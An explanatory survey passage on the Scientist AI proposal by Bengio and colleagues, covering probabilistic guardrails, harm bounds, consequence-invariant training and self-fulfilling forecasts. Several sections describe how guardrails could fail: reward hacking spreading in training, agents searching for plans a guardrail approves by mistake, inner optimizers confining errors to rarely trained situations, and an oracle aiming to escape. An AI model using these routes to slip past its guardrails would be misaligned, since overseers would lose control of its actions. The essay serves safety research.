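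The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. The amount or variety of training might explain the difference, but neither study varied these separately.

### How close trained models come to the posterior

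Language models can approximate Bayesian inference quite well before reward training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models play games in which a familiar tool usually works and the player must decide whether to switch when it fails. Models with enough exposure to such games in their training text split their choices in the proportions that the text implied, with an average error of less than two percentage points. Reinforcement learning then closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap in reward between these models and the best possible policy on new problems, but it did so by moving their choices away from the ideal belief and toward the higher-reward action. When successful switches were rare in training, the models favored the familiar tool more strongly and did worse than they had without reinforcement learning.

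The posterior therefore describes the start of training better than the end. It correctly implies that behavior with almost no probability under the base policy is hard to reinforce, because such behavior is rarely sampled and so rarely rewarded. It is a poor guide to how common a hack will become, since that also depends on the step size, the other prompts and sometimes the random seed. It is even less useful for predicting behavior in unfamiliar situations, where a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers can act differently despite having behaved identically in training.

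If a checker only passes or fails answers, developers can discard the failures instead of training the model, as with the chatbot that must never curse. In the multiplication task, discarding failures would have kept the hack share at 0.128. That is much lower than the 0.56 of the worst model trained with the smaller step size, but five times the 0.025 that training reached when each hack worked on only one prompt.

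## Scientist AI and prediction without goals

Every design so far chooses actions, even if by sampling or imitation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, which would only estimate how probable statements are and leave the choice of actions to people and separate code. In their view, agency requires intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and have few affordances beyond reporting probabilities. Their example of a system without goals is a classifier that engineers train to give accurate probabilities. It has no preference between its categories, but it acquires one if the engineers give one category double weight.

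In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Scientists could use the system for research, and it could act as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. The short-term plan was to adapt existing language models as guardrails. The full system would need training from scratch, because a model pretrained on human text may imitate human goals. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal where Bengio is scientific director, is now developing it.

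### A bound on harm when the true theory is unknown

A guardrail has to estimate risks when it is uncertain which theory of the world is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives limits on how badly the guardrail can underestimate those risks. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent, and they put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.1, 5 and 60 percent, respectively.

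| Rule | Estimated chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Average over the theories | 1.7% |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.05 | 5% |
| Worst plausible theory, α = 0.01 | 60% |
| Theory with the highest product of posterior and harm | 60% |

A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior probability of itself and all the more probable theories. As with the pessimistic imitator, setting α below δ times the true theory's prior probability keeps the true theory plausible with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it remains plausible, the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory is never below the true probability.

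The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. When the data come from the true theory, this reciprocal does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. For example, if the true theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, its posterior probability has at most a 1 percent chance of ever falling below 1 in 100,000. The rule in the last row of the table has a weaker guarantee, which holds only for independent data from an unchanging source and only after some unknown number of observations.

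Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a toy problem with ten actions, in which any reward above a certain level causes an explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable initially. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died and earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging. For 99 percent confidence, the theorem requires α below about 0.00001, which is in the overcautious range. Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died if the guardrail allowed a 10 percent risk per action, because taking that risk on all 25 actions in an episode gives a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

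The guarantee also depends on how people record harm. One theory might predict actual harm and another only recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, but if the records become inaccurate, the theory about recorded harm fits better. A small enough α keeps both theories, so the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harmful under the theory about actual harm.

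### Separating "someone claimed X" from "X"

The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a process called contextualization, which rewrites most text in the predictor's training data as a record that a particular source made a claim. For example, a flat-earth page becomes a record of what the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements appear as plain facts. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that if flat-earth texts flooded the internet, a model that imitates text would start to repeat them, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who make such claims.

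The truth of the claim becomes a latent variable, which the system has to infer because it isn't directly recorded. Suppose a new drug has a 20 percent chance of working. Its maker would announce success with probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it doesn't. An independent laboratory would report success with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. The maker's announcement raises the chance that the drug works to 27 percent, and the laboratory's report then raises it to 75 percent. A hundred websites that copy the announcement add no evidence if they would have copied it whether or not the drug works.

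A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that might account for a record, and the predictor assigns probabilities to them. Whenever someone has claimed X, the Explainer must propose "X is true." Otherwise the predictor could learn what people say without estimating whether they are right. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the Explainer can safely propose misleading arguments as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally.

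Bengio and colleagues expect facts to dominate these explanations, because one fact can account for many claims by different people in different languages. This assumption could fail in a way that is hard to notice. The network's "X is true" might come to mean "experts would agree that X", which also accounts for many claims. The two readings differ only where experts are wrong, and few records would show those errors. The paper suggests checks, such as comparing answers across paraphrases and translations, but it doesn't provide a working method for contextualizing data.

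### Training without feedback from the world

The training target is the posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is a prior over causal models of the world, D_n is a fixed set of n records, and y is the statement in question, given the context x. Training minimizes a loss J, which is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior on every query. Scientist AI therefore still involves optimization, but the score depends only on the prior and the fixed data. If engineers can compute J as specified, optimizing harder brings the predictor closer to the posterior. The remaining gap is between the posterior and the truth, and it comes from the prior, the contextualization and the limits of the data. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, by which they mean calibrated and not strategic. It can still be mistaken.

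If a query's context has probability zero, the posterior is undefined and any answer satisfies the objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recommends rejecting such queries, because a system with a hidden goal could choose answers that advance that goal.

The central rule, consequence-invariance, is that training may never reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. This excludes reinforcement learning from users' reactions and choosing between saved versions by how well they did after release. The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Records of what happened after release may go into the dataset for a later training run.

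The formal rule swaps future outcomes that are equivalent under the prior, and it requires training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the released forecast influences the direction. The prior is symmetric between left and right. If a predictor that is invariant under this swap pushes the number toward +5 from one side of zero, it must push it toward −5 from the other, so it can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

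The exact posterior provably has this symmetry. Checking whether a real training process has it is much harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that black-box tests can hardly establish it. The rule also applies only to training. A company that dropped whichever versions its customers disliked would be selecting predictors by their consequences, even if every training run followed the rule.

### Withholding harmful answers

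The last stage explicitly accounts for the consequences of releasing an answer. Before the system releases one, separate code queries the predictor for the probability p of a specified harmful event H, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The code withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln[p/(1 − p)], by at least a set limit.

An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 percent increases the log-odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 20 to 30 percent increases them by 0.54. With a limit of 0.6, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second, even though the second adds 100 times as much probability of harm.

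Small increases can also accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases add up, the total rise is 10, which takes a risk of 1 in 100,000 to 18 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total increase over the deployment below a second limit, A_safe. They say developers must check or assume this for each use.

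### The safety bound

If the predictor reached the exact posterior, that assumption would be enough to make it safe by the posterior's own estimates. Real training stops short, so the paper's main theorem covers the imperfect predictors along the way. A predictor is dangerous, in the theorem's sense, if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. At every step of training,

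P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is defined by sorting all the predictors that random initialization could produce into narrow bands by their loss J. It is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band. The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most the product of R_shell and C_bad. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, that product is one in a billion. If C_bad is a trillion, the bound is 1 and gives no assurance.

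The proof is short. Within each band, the initial dangerous fraction is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The dangerous fraction after training is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell in every band, and so is the average over the bands. The theorem is only as reassuring as the case that C_bad and R_shell are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove.

For R_shell, they argue that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm would require it to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 mistakes is 10^−20,000.

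An appendix gives a geometric version, in which the predictor's errors point in a random direction in a space with roughly one dimension per query. Suppose the space has a million dimensions, 100 of them matter for harm, and a dangerous predictor needs at least 1 percent of its squared error in those 100. A random direction would put 0.01 percent there on average. By the paper's formula, the fraction of predictors that are dangerous is then below 10^−7,800.

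These tiny numbers depend on the errors being unrelated, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every query. A predictor that misunderstood what counts as psychological harm could misjudge all 10,000 replies. If 1 percent of predictors had this misunderstanding, the dangerous fraction would be 1 percent. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment showed how strongly shared parameters can link a network's answers to different prompts. Bengio and colleagues' theorem doesn't assume independence. The geometric estimate is probably the weakest part of their argument, and they acknowledge that it can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share.

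For C_bad, they point out that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favors dangerous predictors. Such predictors could still become more common by accident if they share a feature that training favors. For example, training might favor networks with a general ability to plan, because planning helps predict people, and that ability might also be more common among dangerous predictors.

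The theorem leaves out several kinds of danger:

- harm that needs only one or a few wrong answers
- honest mistakes from too little data or computing power
- hazards that the posterior itself fails to recognize
- deliberate misuse and adversarial queries
- agents built on top of the predictor, and several predictors interacting

### Evidence so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. The toy problem with explosions tested the 2024 harm bound, and the one experimental paper on LawZero's research list is about whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. Neither tests the 2026 paper's bound. Fornasiere and colleagues say that work on the components is under way.

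Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could refute their claims. Researchers could search a narrow loss band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would prove little, because the search might have missed them. Measuring R_shell directly looks impractical, since randomly initialized networks almost never predict well enough to fall in the bands where trained predictors end up.

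### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) calls such systems oracles and assumes the worst case, an oracle whose goal is to escape. One design in the paper lets the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people have reason to think are safe. Scientist AI is supposed to have no such goal, but its forecasts could still be self-fulfilling.

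Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the system releases a forecast below 20 percent, but a higher forecast would make depositors panic and raise the chance to 90 percent. Forecasts of 5 and 90 percent would both be accurate. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its released forecasts would have no reason to prefer the harmless one, and it might learn to favor forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

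In the 2026 design, the predictor estimates how probable a failure would be if the system released each possible forecast. The surrounding code chooses among the self-consistent forecasts by explicit rules, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that commits least about the future. Either way, a person has to choose the rule. Some events have no self-consistent forecast, such as a traffic jam that drivers avoid whenever the system predicts it. In those cases, the code picks the number that comes closest to being self-consistent.

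*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also suggests asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. This removes the predictor's influence from the question, but the answer may be wrong for the real world, where people do see it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem.

### Hidden knowledge and inner optimizers

A network could contain information that its answers don't reflect. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". In Bengio and colleagues' partial solution, the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, the predictor has to assign each one a probability, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. They accept that beliefs the network can't express in words could remain hidden.

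A more worrying possibility is an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues a goal training never rewarded. The bound covers dangerous predictors whatever causes their errors. A predictor with an inner optimizer would still have to underestimate harm on many critical queries, and training must give such queries a minimum weight, so these errors would raise the loss. But an inner optimizer could keep the increase small by confining its errors to a few situations that training rarely covers. The argument then depends again on such predictors being rare within their loss band.

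### Hypotheses that contain strategic agents

The posterior itself might be untrustworthy if some of its hypotheses involve agents who want to influence the predictions. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that this could happen with the universal prior over computer programs, which favors short ones as Cohen and colleagues' idealized imitator does. The argument runs as follows:

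1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent life might develop in some of them.
2. Its members could work out that predictors elsewhere use their universe as a hypothesis and read some part of it as a forecast.
3. If they wanted to influence those predictors, they could make that part match the real data for a long time, and then change the forecast when an important decision depended on it.
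4. The program doesn't have to spell out this scheme. It specifies only the simple laws and where to read the output, so it might be about as short as an honest explanation, which also has to specify where in our universe the data come from.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replies that writing a hidden goal into a theory makes it longer, and ten extra bits divide its prior probability by 1,024. It adds that working out a complex plan would use computing power that the network needs for accurate prediction. The argument about length applies when someone adds an agent to a theory, but not to Christiano's case, in which the agents develop from simple laws. The argument about computing power is stronger, because no feasible network could simulate a universe until life appeared. A network might still represent a strategic agent with less computation, and the paper says that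 the threat needs more research.

A strategic hypothesis can hide a danger only if it has a large posterior probability. If an honest theory has 1,023 times as much weight, the average estimate of harm is at least 99.9 percent of the honest theory's estimate. The strategic hypothesis could still cause false alarms, because it can add up to 0.1 percentage points to the average. That would matter if the guardrail blocked anything with an estimated risk above one in a million.

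The 2026 paper adds that a posterior can include models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. It would then predict the harm those agents cause, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This is a good reply for agents in our own world, but in Christiano's case the hypothesis itself gives false forecasts of harm, so a posterior that gave it a lot of weight would underestimate the danger. The safety bound would not help, because it depends on the same posterior to identify dangerous predictors.

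Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a related worry in 2023 about models that predict text. If someone asks such a model for a research paper from the future, the most probable author may be a powerful AI with its own aims, and an accurate prediction would reproduce any manipulation that AI put in the text. Scientist AI avoids part of this problem by estimating whether statements are true. Fornasiere and colleagues would also bar public users from asking what an agent would do, since the answer could serve as instructions.

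### Competing with agents and controlling them

Passive data often can't show which of two things causes the other, so a system that runs experiments may learn faster than one that only explains existing records. The 2025 proposal partly addresses this by having the system suggest the most informative experiments for people to carry out. The 2026 design also allows searches and other tools, as long as separate code controls them and their results don't train the predictor to steer the world.

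LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) supports the claim that the same training target serves both accuracy and safety. This is narrower than the paper's description of the result as having no trade-off between the two. The paper doesn't show whether such a predictor would match the abilities of agents trained by reinforcement learning, or what that would cost. This matters if the predictor is used as a guardrail, because the 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards.

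A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the predictor check each step, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover the combined system.

Goodhart's law applies here too, because an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will approve will tend to find plans it approves by mistake. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 10,000 different harmful plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. The 2024 paper lists agents that learn to find such loopholes as an open problem.

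### The value judgments that remain

Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and let others apply their own values, and Scientist AI would give that role to a machine. The machine's designers still make several value judgments. They choose the prior, and consequence-invariance compares only futures that are equally probable under this prior. If the prior favors one outcome, consequence-invariance protects less against steering toward it. The designers also choose which sources to include and which statements to record as plain facts. Bengio and colleagues require the prior and the dataset to be neutral, but they have no test for neutrality.

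Someone also has to define harm and decide whose interests count. The predictor can account for several interpretations of a written definition, but it can't make that decision. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope that an imperfect one is enough for a guardrail, because nothing in the predictor's training optimizes against it. An agent that submits plans to the guardrail would put more optimization pressure on the definition.

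In *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward dispute that honesty ensures safety. Ward also co-wrote the July 2026 paper. The three tie honesty to trust between persons, so they doubt that the word applies to most AI systems. This objection is weak against Bengio and colleagues, who use the word in a technical sense. Their other objections are harder to answer. Honesty is only one value among many, and what it requires depends on a system's social role, which is still unclear for AI. For example, they argue that a speaker who says only true things can be dishonest by telling people less than they need to know, and a guardrail that withholds answers could do that.

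Designers have to set the limits on risk. A lower A_safe allows less harm but makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can weaken the bound. The method also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. If a doctor asks whether two drugs interact and the patient needs treatment within minutes, withholding the answer may be more dangerous than giving it. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.
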